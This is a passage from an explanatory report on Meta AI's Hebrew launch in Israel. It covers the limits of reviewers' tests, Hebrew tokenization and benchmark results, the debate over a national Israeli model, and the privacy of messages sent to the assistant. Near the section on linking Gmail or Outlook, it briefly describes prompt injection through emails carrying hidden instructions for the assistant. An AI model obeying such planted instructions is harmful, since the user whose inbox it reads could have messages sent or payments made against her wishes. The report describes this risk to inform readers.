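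A user might get the right address for a pharmacy and still be unhappy, because she does not want an advertising company to know that she needed one. Kahan raised this objection to the product's design on launch day, when he wrote that Meta's habit of pushing into every area of life to sell advertising might keep privacy-minded people away. Diaz (2026), in *Meta pulls the plug on Muse Image following Instagram uproar*, reports the same type of objection to the tagging feature in Muse Image, a problem that sharper pictures would have made worse.

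Meta can fix a missing button with ordinary software work, and problems caused by a staged release go away with time. Correcting wrong answers usually requires changing the model or its sources. Objections to advertising are the hardest to address because Meta makes most of its money from it.

### What one journalist's trial can show

In a hands-on test, a journalist tries a product with a few requests and no fixed scoring. This works well for finding problems that appear every time. For example, one attempt is enough to show that an app has no button for the assistant, at least for that account on that day. A journalist can also judge how pleasant the assistant is to use, which benchmarks rarely measure.

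A first review is a poor way to measure how often an assistant's answers are wrong. If an assistant gets one answer in ten wrong and a reporter asks it twenty unrelated questions, the chance that all twenty answers are correct is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Roughly one reporter in eight would find no mistakes and might reasonably call the assistant reliable, while another might find four and call it hopeless.

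Comparisons between assistants are even less reliable. Suppose one assistant makes mistakes in one answer out of ten and a rival in one out of five, and the reporter asks both the same number of questions. If the mistakes occur independently, the worse assistant will still match or beat the better one about a quarter of the time. Asking hundreds of questions would make this very unlikely, but few newspaper articles have room for that much testing.

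A reporter who asks for recipes and birthday greetings will also get a different impression of Meta AI from one who asks about Israeli tax law. The same request can produce different answers, because a language model normally picks each token with some randomness. Because Meta was updating the model that July, two reviewers could have used different versions without knowing it.

To compare Meta AI with ChatGPT and Gemini more fairly, reviewers could ask all three the same Hebrew questions on the same day, repeat each question several times, and have Hebrew speakers grade the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them.

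## How well language models handle Hebrew

Meta promised natural Hebrew and Walla reported full Hebrew, but neither term has an agreed meaning. At a minimum, an assistant with full Hebrew has to understand a message, reply grammatically to a man or a woman, know something about Israel and display the answer in the right order, all of which are harder than translating the menus.

Hebrew makes several of these tasks harder than English does. No published source connects these difficulties with the obstacles in the Globes test.

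### Unwritten vowels

Hebrew letters are almost all consonants. Small marks called nikud show the vowels, but adults usually write without them. Readers fill in the vowels from context, as an English reader could with "th brbr ws lt".

The three letters ספר, roughly s-p-r, can be read as *sefer* ("book"), *sapar* ("barber") or *siper* ("told"). Many writers follow the spelling rules for text without nikud and add a letter to "told", making it סיפר, but "book" and "barber" still look identical.

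The Hebrew word ספר can mean "barber" or "book". Someone who asks Meta AI for a good ספר near Dizengoff Street in Tel Aviv almost certainly wants a barber, while someone who asks for a good ספר about Dizengoff Street wants a book. "The ספר was excellent" could mean either, so the model has to use the earlier messages to tell which is meant. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers according to the tokens around it, so a word like "near" can shift the representation of ספר towards "barber".

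*Do Pretrained Contextual Language Models Distinguish between Hebrew Homograph Analyses?* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 75 common words with two to five readings each, using about 150,000 hand-labelled sentences. The best model, AlephBERT, was good at separating readings that differed in grammar, such as a noun and a verb, but noticeably worse when they differed only in meaning. This suggests that "barber" and "book", both masculine singular nouns, should be harder to tell apart than either is from "told". However, just five of the 75 words had readings that differed only in meaning, and the models were much smaller and older than those behind today's assistants.

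The same researchers point out that some readings are much rarer than others. The word מהם can mean "from them" or "what are", and the first meaning is more than 50 times as common in ordinary text. A program that always chose "from them" would be right about 98% of the time but would misread every question that used "what are".

### Several words written as one

Hebrew attaches short words such as "and", "in", "from" and "the" to the front of the next word. *What's Wrong with Hebrew NLP?* (2019) gives the example וכשמהמעבדה, a single written word that means "and when from the lab".

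The word ובבית combines ו ("and"), ב ("in") and בית ("house"). It usually means "and in the house", but it can also mean "and in a house", because after ב the definite article is heard in speech but not written. Only the context shows whether the writer has a particular house in mind.

A first letter may also look like a prefix without being one. The word הקפה can mean "the coffee", with ה as "the", but it can also mean "orbit" or "her perimeter". Software has to divide the word correctly to interpret the sentence, but the correct division depends on what the sentence means.

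### How a model splits ובבית into tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. The model does not receive ובבית already divided into "and", "in" and "house". Developers usually make the list with a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new token and repeats until the list reaches the planned size. English usually dominates the sample, so common English words become whole tokens while many Hebrew words remain in pieces.

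Here are three ways a tokenizer could cut ובבית. They illustrate the possibilities and do not come from a particular model.

| Pieces | Number of tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ו + ב + ב + י + ת | 5 | Single letters |
| ובב + ית | 2 | A cut through the middle of "house" |
| ו + ב + בית | 3 | "And", "in" and "house" |

*Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* (Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a standard tokenizer with a list of 2,000 tokens cut לעבוד, "to work", into לע and בוד. This is the shortest split but not the most useful one, because neither piece means anything. It also separates the letters of the root, ע-ב-ד, which appears in other words about work. Hebrew often puts other letters between the letters of a root, so even a better cut may not keep them together. The paper's method, Splinter, rearranges the letters before tokenization.

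Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much these splits increase the number of tokens. They took 997 English sentences with human translations, divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in the English original, and averaged the results. Hebrew needed 3.69 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.68 times as many with that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 1.49 times as many with GPT-4o's.

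Counting tokens per word makes the gap between Hebrew and English look larger. *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's tokenizer turned 35 billion Hebrew words into 196 billion tokens, or 5.6 per word. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports about 1.2 tokens per word for English with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Comparing whole sentences is fairer, because a single Hebrew word like ובבית ("and in the house") can take four English words to translate.

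Extra tokens do not by themselves make an answer wrong, but they make it slower and more expensive to produce and leave less room for a long conversation. They are also fairly easy to reduce. The developers of the Hebrew model DictaLM 2.0 more than halved the number of tokens per word by adding 1,000 Hebrew tokens to an existing tokenizer. Churchill and Skiena's study came out before Muse Spark, and Llama 3's result is a poor guide to the newer model because Meta rebuilt its models in between.

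### Speaking to a man or a woman

Hebrew, unlike English, has different forms for addressing a man and a woman. "Are you tired?" is אתה עייף to a man and את עייפה to a woman. Commands and many verbs change too, so an assistant giving a recipe has to choose a masculine or feminine form even for "add the eggs".

Users often reveal their gender without meaning to. A woman who writes "I'm looking for a recipe" will normally use the feminine מחפשת, and a good assistant should then address her in the feminine for the rest of the conversation. Without such a clue, it can guess or use neutral wording, which may sound stiff. The feminine "you", את, is a further complication because it is spelled the same as a very common word that marks the object of a verb.

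The researchers who tested the 75 ambiguous words acknowledged that feminine forms were underrepresented in their sentences, even after they added text from women's blogs. An assistant trained on text with a similar imbalance may use masculine forms too often. The benchmarks described below do not score gendered forms separately, so a model could do well on all of them and still address women in the masculine.

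### Hebrew mixed with English and numbers

Hebrew runs from right to left, but English words and numbers inside a Hebrew sentence run from left to right. The sentence "הטיסה LY315 ממריאה ב-14:30" ("Flight LY315 takes off at 14:30") contains both directions.

Displaying Hebrew from right to left is mainly a problem for the app. Computers store the characters in reading order, and the model works with that order, while separate software arranges them on the screen. If that software sets the wrong direction for a paragraph, a full stop or a flight number may appear in the wrong place. The user then sees a jumbled answer even though the model wrote it correctly. A benchmark that checks only the stored text will miss this error.

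*Dicta-LM 3.0* (Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the model received a long web search result in another language, it would continue in that language instead of the user's. The researchers corrected this with extra training examples. The finding is relevant to any assistant that searches English pages for Hebrew speakers, but it is not evidence that Meta AI does the same.

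### Less text to learn from

The 35 billion words of Hebrew used to train DictaLM 2.0 were the largest Hebrew collection its developers knew of in 2024. For Dicta-LM 3.0, they gathered about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew from websites, social media, news, parliamentary transcripts and digitised books. A single collection of educational English web pages that they also drew on contains 1.3 trillion tokens, about thirteen times as many.

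The researchers' experiment gives some idea of what a model lacks when it is trained on little Hebrew. They continued training Mistral Small 3.1, a general model from the French company Mistral, on three parts Hebrew to one part English. Its score on questions about Israel rose from 58.5 to 82.7. Its average over six Hebrew tasks rose much less, from 66.0 to 72.5, and its reading comprehension score fell slightly. The general model was apparently already fairly good at Hebrew but weaker on facts about Israel. A smaller model from the chip company NVIDIA improved much more evenly, so weaker models may also need more training in the language itself.

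### What the Hebrew benchmarks found

The main public comparison is the Open Hebrew LLM Leaderboard, which Mafat, the Defence Ministry's research directorate, runs with DICTA, an Israeli centre for text analysis that also develops the Dicta models. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Open Leaderboard for Hebrew LLMs!* explains that existing leaderboards lacked tests suited to Hebrew. This one began with four tasks: answering questions about a passage, recognising whether a text is positive or negative, deciding what a pronoun refers to, and translating.

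The reading test has 1,436 questions, the sentiment test has 3,000 examples, and the translation test has 1,000 sentences, which models translate in both directions. The organisers later added questions about Israel and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each model sees a few solved examples before it answers. The reading questions come from *HeQ* (2025), which was first published in 2023. ChatGPT did worst of the models tested in that research and often picked out the wrong part of the passage. Newer general models have improved so much that this result is now only of historical interest.

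In 2026, DICTA's researchers introduced another set of tests for chat models, this time without solved examples. They had each model summarise 1,000 Hebrew documents and translate English paragraphs of 20 to 40 words, and GPT-4o judged whether the result was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A win earned one point and a tie half a point, so a score of 50 means the model was level with Gemini. They also asked 300 multiple-choice trivia questions about Israel, repeated the pronoun test and had models add nikud to sentences. *Nakdan* (2020), which describes a tool that adds nikud automatically, explains that this means choosing among the possible words for each spelling, which is the problem with ספר.

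*When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) examined words that look or sound alike in Arabic and Hebrew. Some share a meaning, but others do not. Hebrew *lechem* means bread, for example, while the related Arabic word means meat. In each of 2,222 questions, models saw an Arabic sentence and a Hebrew sentence and had to decide whether one or both used the word correctly. A model can fail because of its Arabic, so the test does not measure Hebrew alone.

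In the newest study, *HeRE*, Keinan, Cohen and Tsarfaty (2026) gave models passages from Hebrew Wikipedia and asked whether each passage supported a particular fact, such as a person's place of birth. They compared the answers with 500 hand-labelled examples and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of facts accepted by the model that were in the text with the share of facts in the text that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

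For each test, the table shows results for a strong general model, the best-performing model built for Hebrew, and the best-performing model from Meta. Gemma is Google's family of downloadable models.

| Test | General model | Model built for Hebrew | Meta's model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open leaderboard, average of six tasks | Mistral Large: 75.7 | Dicta-LM 3.0 24B: 72.5 | Llama 3.1 70B: 72.6 | Shmidman and colleagues, 2026 |
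| Summaries, 50 = level with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B: 44.5 | Dicta-LM 3.0 24B: 56.9 | Llama 3.3 70B: 37.8 | Shmidman and colleagues, 2026 |
| Trivia about Israel, % correct | Gemma 3 27B: 45.5 | Dicta-LM 3.0 24B: 60.1 | Llama 3.3 70B: 60.1 | Shmidman and colleagues, 2026 |
| Adding nikud, % of words correct | Gemma 3 27B: 60.2 | Dicta-LM 3.0 24B: 86.9 | Llama 3.3 70B: 4.1 | Shmidman and colleagues, 2026 |
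| Arabic and Hebrew word meanings, % correct | GPT-5.4: 79.0 | DictaLM 2.0: 32.7 | Llama 3.3 70B: 57.2 | Liang and colleagues |
| Facts supported by a passage, F1 | GPT-5.4: 0.921 | Dicta-LM 3.0 24B: 0.861 | No Llama or Muse model | Keinan and colleagues |

The Hebrew model does well for its size. It has 24 billion parameters ("24B"), the adjustable numbers inside a model, so it is about a third as large as the Llama models in the table and a fifth as large as Mistral Large. It also led the open leaderboard on questions about Israel. Its lead in nikud is less surprising, since its developers trained it specifically for that task. The summary score depends on GPT-4o's judgement of Hebrew, which may not match an Israeli reader's.

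Stronger models than these models were available. An undated table from the same leaderboard project, *Comparative Analysis of Top-Tier AI Models*, covers commercial models up to GPT-5. On questions about Israel, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 91%, while Dicta-LM 3.0 scored 83% on the open leaderboard. Comparing the two tables is reasonable because two models had the same score in both, 66% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B and 60% for Aya Expanse 32B.

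The October 2026 results support the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.917 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.915, about the same as GPT-5.4. The Hebrew model Dicta-LM 3.0 scored 0.861, and only after extra training on a related Hebrew task. Each score has an uncertainty of about ±0.02, so the Hebrew model's lower score is probably not due to chance. Amir Cohen, who co-wrote the study, also worked on Dicta-LM 3.0, so a bias against it is unlikely. However, the researchers chose each model's best settings using these same 500 examples, and Gemma 4's score fell to 0.844 on 500 new ones.

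The study also found that models did as well with instructions in Hebrew as in English, or slightly better, so Israelis gain nothing by switching to English, at least for this kind of task.

DictaLM 2.0's result in the Arabic test is weak evidence about today's Hebrew-built models. It is a small model from 2024, and its score of 32.7% is no better than guessing among three possible answers. Llama's result is more informative. It was right about 80% of the time when the words shared a meaning, but only 8% of the time when their meanings differed. It mostly accepted both sentences, apparently because the words looked alike.

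None of these tests included Muse Spark. The open leaderboard ranks only models that anyone can download, and Muse Spark isn't one of them. Llama 4 Scout, the newest Meta model on the leaderboard, scored 61% on questions about Israel, while the older Llama 3.1 70B scored 73%, so Meta's newer models have not always known more about the country. Muse Spark probably handles Hebrew decently, given its strong general results, but someone would have to run the Hebrew tests on it to compare it with ChatGPT and Gemini. That is more practical now that developers can pay for access to version 1.1.

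### Should Israel build its own model?

If foreign models already lead on Hebrew tests, Israel needs a reason other than test performance to build its own. *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?* (Sobelman and Genkin, 2025), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, makes the case mainly on grounds of control. Models learn largely from English text and reflect the outlook of its writers and of the companies that train them. Israel also has no say over what a foreign company changes in its models or where it processes Israelis' data.

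Sobelman and Genkin's practical example is a chatbot that Israel's judiciary planned for about 900 judges, registrars and assistants. Media reports said it used Google's Gemini, and they warn that citizens' data might have to leave the country. An open Hebrew model could run on the courts' own computers. This is the strongest part of their case because it holds even if Gemini writes better Hebrew.

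Their argument about culture is weaker. They criticise the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for following the state's account of the Tiananmen Square massacre, but they want an Israeli model because it would support "Israel's national narratives". A government could use such a model to promote its own version of events, and Israelis disagree about many of those narratives. A model that knew more about Israeli history, places and slang would be useful even if it weren't meant to support them.

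Sobelman and Genkin acknowledge that training a large model from scratch would be expensive. They cite estimates of $850 million to more than $1 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, including the computers. They also doubt that the tens of trillions of words needed for training exist in Hebrew. They propose adapting an existing model instead, as DICTA has done. This is far cheaper but gives Israel less independence. The three sizes of Dicta-LM 3.0 started from models made by Mistral, NVIDIA and the Chinese company Alibaba. Israel would own the adapted model and could keep running it, but would still depend on foreign companies to release a good enough model to adapt next time.

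### What the government funded

The Israeli government has funded Hebrew language technology for several years, but more slowly than it planned. The State Comptroller's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined a national programme for 2021 to 2023 that set aside 180 million shekels for language processing in Hebrew and Arabic. By the end of 2023 the responsible bodies had committed 138 million shekels, or 76%, compared with 40% for the programme as a whole.

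The 138 million included 37 million for a Hebrew and Arabic language model that the Defence Ministry's research directorate ordered from an international company. The directorate signed the contract on 31 December 2023, the last day of the programme's first phase, so the money was promised but not yet spent. When that phase ended, Israel still had no Hebrew and Arabic model for government use or for dealing with citizens. The State Comptroller warned that the delay could seriously hamper public services. The comptroller's shorter summary, *National preparedness in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024), recommended moving the project forward and bringing the model into government ministries.

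Computing power was further behind, with the government having used about 30 million of the 270 million shekels approved for the first phase, or 11%. The delay matters for a national model because even adapting an existing model takes a lot of hardware. DICTA trained Dicta-LM 3.0 on 80 of NVIDIA's high-end chips, with early access to one of the company's cloud services.

The state has also funded smaller projects. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Next step in Artificial Intelligence applications in Hebrew and Arabic* announced about 30 million shekels for 17 projects, including speech transcription, a model trained on hospital records and a method for detecting invented answers in Hebrew. The Defence Ministry's language programme sponsors the open leaderboard. These projects may help ordinary users more than a single national model would, because any company, including Meta, can use open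 Hebrew data and tests to improve its own assistant.

The comptroller expected the first version of the government's model by mid-2025, but it is unclear whether it arrived on time. In October 2025, Sobelman and Genkin wrote that Israel had still not developed a national model, though they may have meant something more ambitious than a tool for government offices.

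## What happens to messages sent to the assistant

On launch day, Kahan warned that Meta's drive to sell advertising might keep privacy-minded people away from the assistant. Meta's documents give some reason for caution about anything sent to Meta AI, but they do not support the more common fear that the assistant reads everybody's WhatsApp conversations.

Suppose Noa, who has a bad back, is planning a hike with her relatives. She tells her sister about the pain on WhatsApp, then asks in the Meta AI chat which boots would suit her. Later, in the family group, her cousin types "@Meta AI" and asks for an easy trail for someone with back trouble. All three messages reveal something about Noa's health, but Meta can read only the two sent to Meta AI, not the one to her sister.

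### A message between two people

Noa's phone encrypts the message before sending it, and her sister's phone decrypts it. WhatsApp does this with the Signal protocol, which prevents anyone in between from reading the message. WhatsApp states in its privacy FAQ that nobody outside a personal chat can read it, including WhatsApp and Meta.

WhatsApp says in its Hebrew privacy policy for users outside Europe that it deletes messages from its servers after delivering them. If the recipient's phone is off, WhatsApp keeps the encrypted message for up to 30 days while it tries again, then deletes it. It also temporarily stores forwarded photos and videos in encrypted form.

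Encryption hides what Noa wrote, but WhatsApp still collects other information, including when and how often she uses the app, her phone model, battery level and IP address, which reveals her approximate location. WhatsApp says it keeps no general log of who is messaging whom, though it can see this once it has identified a problem such as spam. Courts sometimes order it to hand the information over.

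Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* found in October 2025 that WhatsApp left end-to-end encryption of cloud backups off by default. If Noa's sister makes an ordinary backup, she may expose their conversation even if Noa has protected her own copy. The review also reports an allegation by Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former security chief, that around 1,500 engineers could freely access user data without proper controls. WhatsApp replied that the complaint misrepresented the team's work and that the US Labor Department had dismissed it. As the review describes it, the allegation is about access to user data in general, not about breaking message encryption.

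Meta says it does not use messages like Noa's for advertising. In *Privacy Matters* (2023), it also promises not to train its AI on private messages with friends and family, unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI. In 2025, viral posts claimed that Meta AI could read private chats unless users changed a setting. EFF, an American digital rights group, called this false, although it has serious concerns about how much other data WhatsApp collects.

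Many businesses use Meta to store their WhatsApp messages with customers, and WhatsApp does not count those chats as end-to-end encrypted. If Noa asks a shop about boots, the shop can use what she writes for its own marketing, including advertising on Meta's services.

### A question to Meta AI in its own chat

When Noa asks Meta AI about boots, the question goes to Meta. In an ordinary chat with the assistant, the company's systems have to read the question to answer it. WhatsApp discloses this and advises people to send the assistant only what they are "comfortable with it remembering".

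Meta does not set a fixed limit on how long it keeps messages sent to the assistant. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 23 July, says the company decides case by case, based on what its products need, its legal duties and its own interests. The policy also allows people, not only software, to review information in some cases. Police and courts can request this information, as they can a search engine's records, but people tend to tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box.

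The policy lists messages exchanged with Meta's AI among the data the company uses to develop AI for its own products and for third parties. Meta may therefore use Noa's question to train a later model. The company does not say which conversations it picks or how much identifying detail it removes first.

*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) examines how the policy's wording changed in December 2025. The policy now covers a user's requests, the AI's answers, the actions the user asked for and any feedback. Meta also removed a statement that it would not share identifying details, such as a username, with third parties unless the user had put them in a message to the AI. Users can no longer cite that promise, but its removal does not prove that Meta shares usernames, and the company maintains that it never sells people's information.

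### A question in a group

When someone in a WhatsApp group asks Meta AI a question, the question goes to Meta, but everything else in the group stays encrypted. The Quint, an Indian news site that checked one of the viral claims, found the same rule in WhatsApp's help centre: Meta can read only messages that mention @Meta AI or that someone shares with it.

It does learn that someone in the group has a bad back. If the cousin wrote Noa's name, it learns that too, and he did not need her permission. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Social Media Today confirmed that private messages can train the company's AI if "you or someone in the chat" shares them. Naidu notes that the policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user.

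WhatsApp replies that the assistant is optional and that only a participant in a chat can call on it, not Meta or WhatsApp. This answers the charge of spying, but it is a less convincing answer to Noa, because another participant chose to use the assistant.

She can reduce the risk with Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting WhatsApp introduced in April 2025. It stops people from using Meta AI in a chat, exporting the conversation or automatically saving its photos to their phones. It is off by default, and Noa has to turn it on for each chat. As EFF points out, any group member can turn it off unless an administrator restricts who may edit the settings. In a two-person chat, either person can turn it off, though WhatsApp shows a notice when that happens.

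### Advertising based on AI chats

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. When it announced the change that October, Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or advertisements for boots (Meta, 2025). The policy covers typed and spoken conversations, but not those from before 16 December.

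Meta says it does not use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, political views, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. PolitiFact reports more cautiously that Meta says it designed the system to avoid this. Noa's question mentions both boots, which Meta can use for advertising, and her back, which it says it does not use. Meta has not explained how it separates the two when they appear in one sentence. The promise also covers only advertisements, so it is unclear whether a chat about back pain can influence the posts she sees or be used to train a model.

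Users cannot opt out of the policy, according to Fortune (2025). Meta says they can adjust what they see through Ads Preferences and their feed controls. Those tools might remove the boot advertisements, but they do not stop Meta from using the conversation. Another Fortune (2025) article reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually earn money through advertising or subscriptions. Kahan's concern about Meta's motives fits this earlier public statement.

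#### Whether the policy covers Israel

At first, Meta exempted only the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* lists the same three and confirms that people elsewhere could not opt out.

Israel is not on the list of exceptions, so the policy very probably applied to Israelis from the day the assistant launched there. Meta has not confirmed this for Israel specifically. It announced the change for "most regions" before it offered Meta AI in Israel.

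#### Whether WhatsApp chats count

Meta says it will not use a person's WhatsApp chats with Meta AI to personalise what they see on Instagram or Facebook unless they have added their WhatsApp account to Accounts Center, an optional feature that links accounts on Meta's services. If they have added it, asking Meta AI about boots on WhatsApp can affect what they see on Instagram.

This weakens the advertising objection for an Israeli who uses the assistant only in WhatsApp and has never linked the account. But people may link their accounts for an unrelated reason, such as posting a WhatsApp Status to Instagram, and forget that the link also affects advertising. Keeping the accounts separate may not stop Meta from training on the messages, because its promise covers only personalisation.

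WhatsApp also shows advertisements in its Status and Channels features, but not among personal chats. It says it uses limited information to choose them, such as a user's country or city, their language and the channels they follow. For people who have linked their accounts, it also uses information from Facebook and Instagram.

#### Purchases that influence the answers

On 9 June 2026, three weeks before the Israeli launch, Meta also announced that it would use information from other businesses to personalise its AI's answers. If an online shop tells Meta that Noa bought a tent, the assistant might take that into account when she asks about a weekend in the Galilee.

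Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) stresses that the company already received this information from other businesses for advertising and is collecting nothing new. It also says that users stay in control through a setting called "Activity from other businesses". But Meta discontinued a second setting, which let people disconnect such information from their accounts. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026), the remaining setting stops Meta from using the information for personalisation, but Meta has not said that it deletes the information or separates it from the account. eWeek also notes that the announcement does not mention training models on the information.

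Meta began the change in July in the United States and several other countries. Particle News lists the places Meta left out at first: the European region, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Thailand, South Africa, Turkey, South Korea, Ecuador, Nigeria and Kenya. Israel is not on the list, but Meta introduced the change in stages, so it is unclear when it reached Israelis.

### Incognito Chat

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for conversations with Meta AI that even Meta is not supposed to be able to read. *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company wanted to ease worries about the sensitive things people tell its chatbot. Meta promised "a space to think and explore ideas without anyone watching", according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026).

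To use it, Noa would tap an icon in her chat with Meta AI and ask about her back. The question still goes to Meta's servers, but it enters a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. The language model reads the question and writes the answer inside that area. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, Meta's engineers and commercial systems cannot access the contents, and its logs do not record them.

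Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* reports that Meta does not store the conversation on its servers. When Noa leaves the app or locks her phone, the session ends and the assistant keeps no memory of it, according to Quartz (2026). This is good for privacy, but if she wants to continue the next day, she has to explain about her back again.

Incognito Chat uses a system called Private Processing, which Meta (2025) described a year earlier as a way to summarise WhatsApp messages without the company seeing them. If the cousin asks for a summary of the family group, the text passes through Meta's servers, but Meta says it cannot read the messages. Typing "@Meta AI" uses a different process, and the cousin may not know that the two differ in privacy.

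#### What outside reviewers made of it

Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* is a legal analysis that welcomes Incognito Chat as the biggest structural advance in chatbot privacy in two years. Meta can read ordinary chats, so users rely on it to keep its promises about them, whereas Incognito Chat is designed to stop Meta from reading the text at all. Meta used this to criticise rivals, saying that the companies behind other "incognito" modes can still see the questions and answers.

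According to the same analysis, the design limits Meta's ability to train on these chats or build a memory from them. Meta's moderators cannot read the chats either, even when someone asks how to hurt another person, so any checks for dangerous requests have to run automatically inside the sealed area.

The protection also differs slightly from that of her message to her sister, which only the two phones can decrypt. A computer that Meta owns decrypts Incognito Chat messages, so a flaw in the sealed area could expose the conversation. Outside audits are therefore important. EFF mentions two of Private Processing, which found problems and recorded what Meta did to fix them. This is reassuring about the underlying system, but the audits came out in 2025, before Incognito Chat existed, so they could not test the finished product.

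#### Whether Israelis can use it

In May, WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to WhatsApp, reported that some users had Incognito Chat and that more would get it over the following weeks. By August it was also in the Meta AI app. Neither Meta nor the Israeli launch reports appear to have confirmed that it works in Israel or in Hebrew.

Israelis can check whether they have the mode by looking for its icon in their chat with Meta AI. Users who have it still need to choose it, and Meta can still read ordinary chats. The mode would not have protected Noa from her cousin's question in the group, because the icon appears only in a direct chat with the assistant.

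### Linking Gmail or Outlook

Israelis could link a Gmail or Outlook account to the assistant from launch day. An inbox can reveal much more than a chat, because it may contain medical results, bank letters and messages from people who have never used Meta AI. Linking an account makes sense for some tasks, such as finding a guesthouse booking, but the account also contains emails unrelated to the task.

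Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reported in August that Meta's privacy policy allows the company to use data people share with it, including data from business Google accounts, to train future AI and help target advertisements. However, Meta promises on a help page about its smart glasses that it will never train its models on data from a linked Google or Outlook calendar. Both statements can be true if calendars are an exception to the policy. The help page does not extend the promise to email, so it is safer to assume that the general policy applies there.

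For calendars, Meta says it stores only events from the past few months and the next few. Users can disconnect a calendar in the settings, which ends Meta AI's access to it. Meta does not say on that page whether it then deletes the events it has already stored. Meta described the feature there as available only in English in the United States, with other countries to follow from September, so the page is a limited guide to what Israelis could link in June.

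A linked inbox also makes prompt injection easy to attempt, because anyone who knows Noa's address can email her hidden instructions for the assistant. Muse Spark 1.1 resisted such attacks much better than the first version, but they are more dangerous if an assistant can send messages or pay for things, as the separate Muse agent could from September 2026.

### Removing the assistant and deleting its data

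heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* reported in 2025 that users could not remove the blue Meta AI ring from WhatsApp's start page. There is no sign that Israelis received a version with an off switch. Meta's reply is that nobody has to use the assistant, and that it knows nothing about people who never write to it.

BGR's *I Don't Want Meta AI In WhatsApp* accepts that the assistant leaves the encryption of personal messages intact but still objects to having it in the app, partly because of what Meta could learn for advertising.

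Users have more control over what the assistant remembers. When it saves a detail, such as Noa's bad back, a "Memory updated" notice appears below the message. Users can tap the notice to see the detail and delete it, according to Freelance Informer. BGR reported that typing "/reset-ai" deletes messages sent to the assistant.

Deleting a message does not remove its influence from a model that Meta has already trained on it. Training makes small changes to the numbers inside the model, and a company can't easily identify which changes came from one message. Someone who wants to keep a subject out of training therefore has to make that decision before writing to the assistant about it.

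The Mozilla Foundation's reviewer recommends keeping WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, turning on Advanced Chat Privacy and not using Meta AI. The first two are sensible for almost anyone. Giving up the assistant is excessive for somebody who only wants a recipe, since they can avoid most of the risk by leaving out names, health problems and other people's secrets.

### Israel's privacy law

Amendment 13 to Israel's Privacy Protection Law of 1981 took effect on 14 August 2025, ten months before the launch. It brought Israeli protections closer to European standards, according to the Library of Congress' *Israel* (2025). Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty also gives privacy constitutional protection, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains.

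The law covers much of what people tell an assistant. Even before the amendment took effect, the definition of personal data given in DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Israel* included a person's health, finances, opinions and beliefs. Information about Noa's back clearly fits that definition.

Companies that process sensitive data on a large scale, or systematically monitor people, must appoint a privacy protection officer. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says this officer must work independently and report directly to senior management. The amendment also requires companies to tell people more about how their data is used. The *2025 Year-End Review* by the Israeli law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande adds that boards must actively oversee data processing and security.

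An assistant that answers health questions from many Israelis would seem to meet the test of scale. It is less clear how these duties apply to a company that serves Israelis from abroad. Under WhatsApp's Hebrew policy, the provider is an American company that may transfer users' information to the United States and other countries with different privacy laws.

Consent would probably be the most difficult issue in any case against Meta. Barnea Jaffa Lande reports that Israel's Privacy Protection Authority has published a draft statement that significantly changes how companies must obtain consent. Meta can argue that it publishes its policy, that it notified users by email and in its apps before the December 2025 change, and that people choose to write to the assistant. But Meta did not yet offer the assistant in Israel when it sent that notice. The argument is weaker still for Noa's cousin's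 message, because the person it described had not written it.

The penalties are large enough to matter even to Meta. Or-Hof, an Israeli privacy lawyer, writes that the authority can impose fines of up to 5% of annual turnover, and that people can also sue for damages. The head of the authority said in a webinar that it would begin enforcing the amended law and might impose some penalties without a warning (Ravia and Hammer, 2025, *Israel*). Barnea Jaffa Lande wrote at the end of 2025 that enforcement across the market had begun.

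The authority does not appear to have commented publicly on Meta AI or taken action over it. This does not mean that it has approved the assistant, and it could be investigating without having announced it. But Israel has not had a public intervention like the one that delayed Meta AI in Europe.

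## Changes to the assistant from August to December 2026

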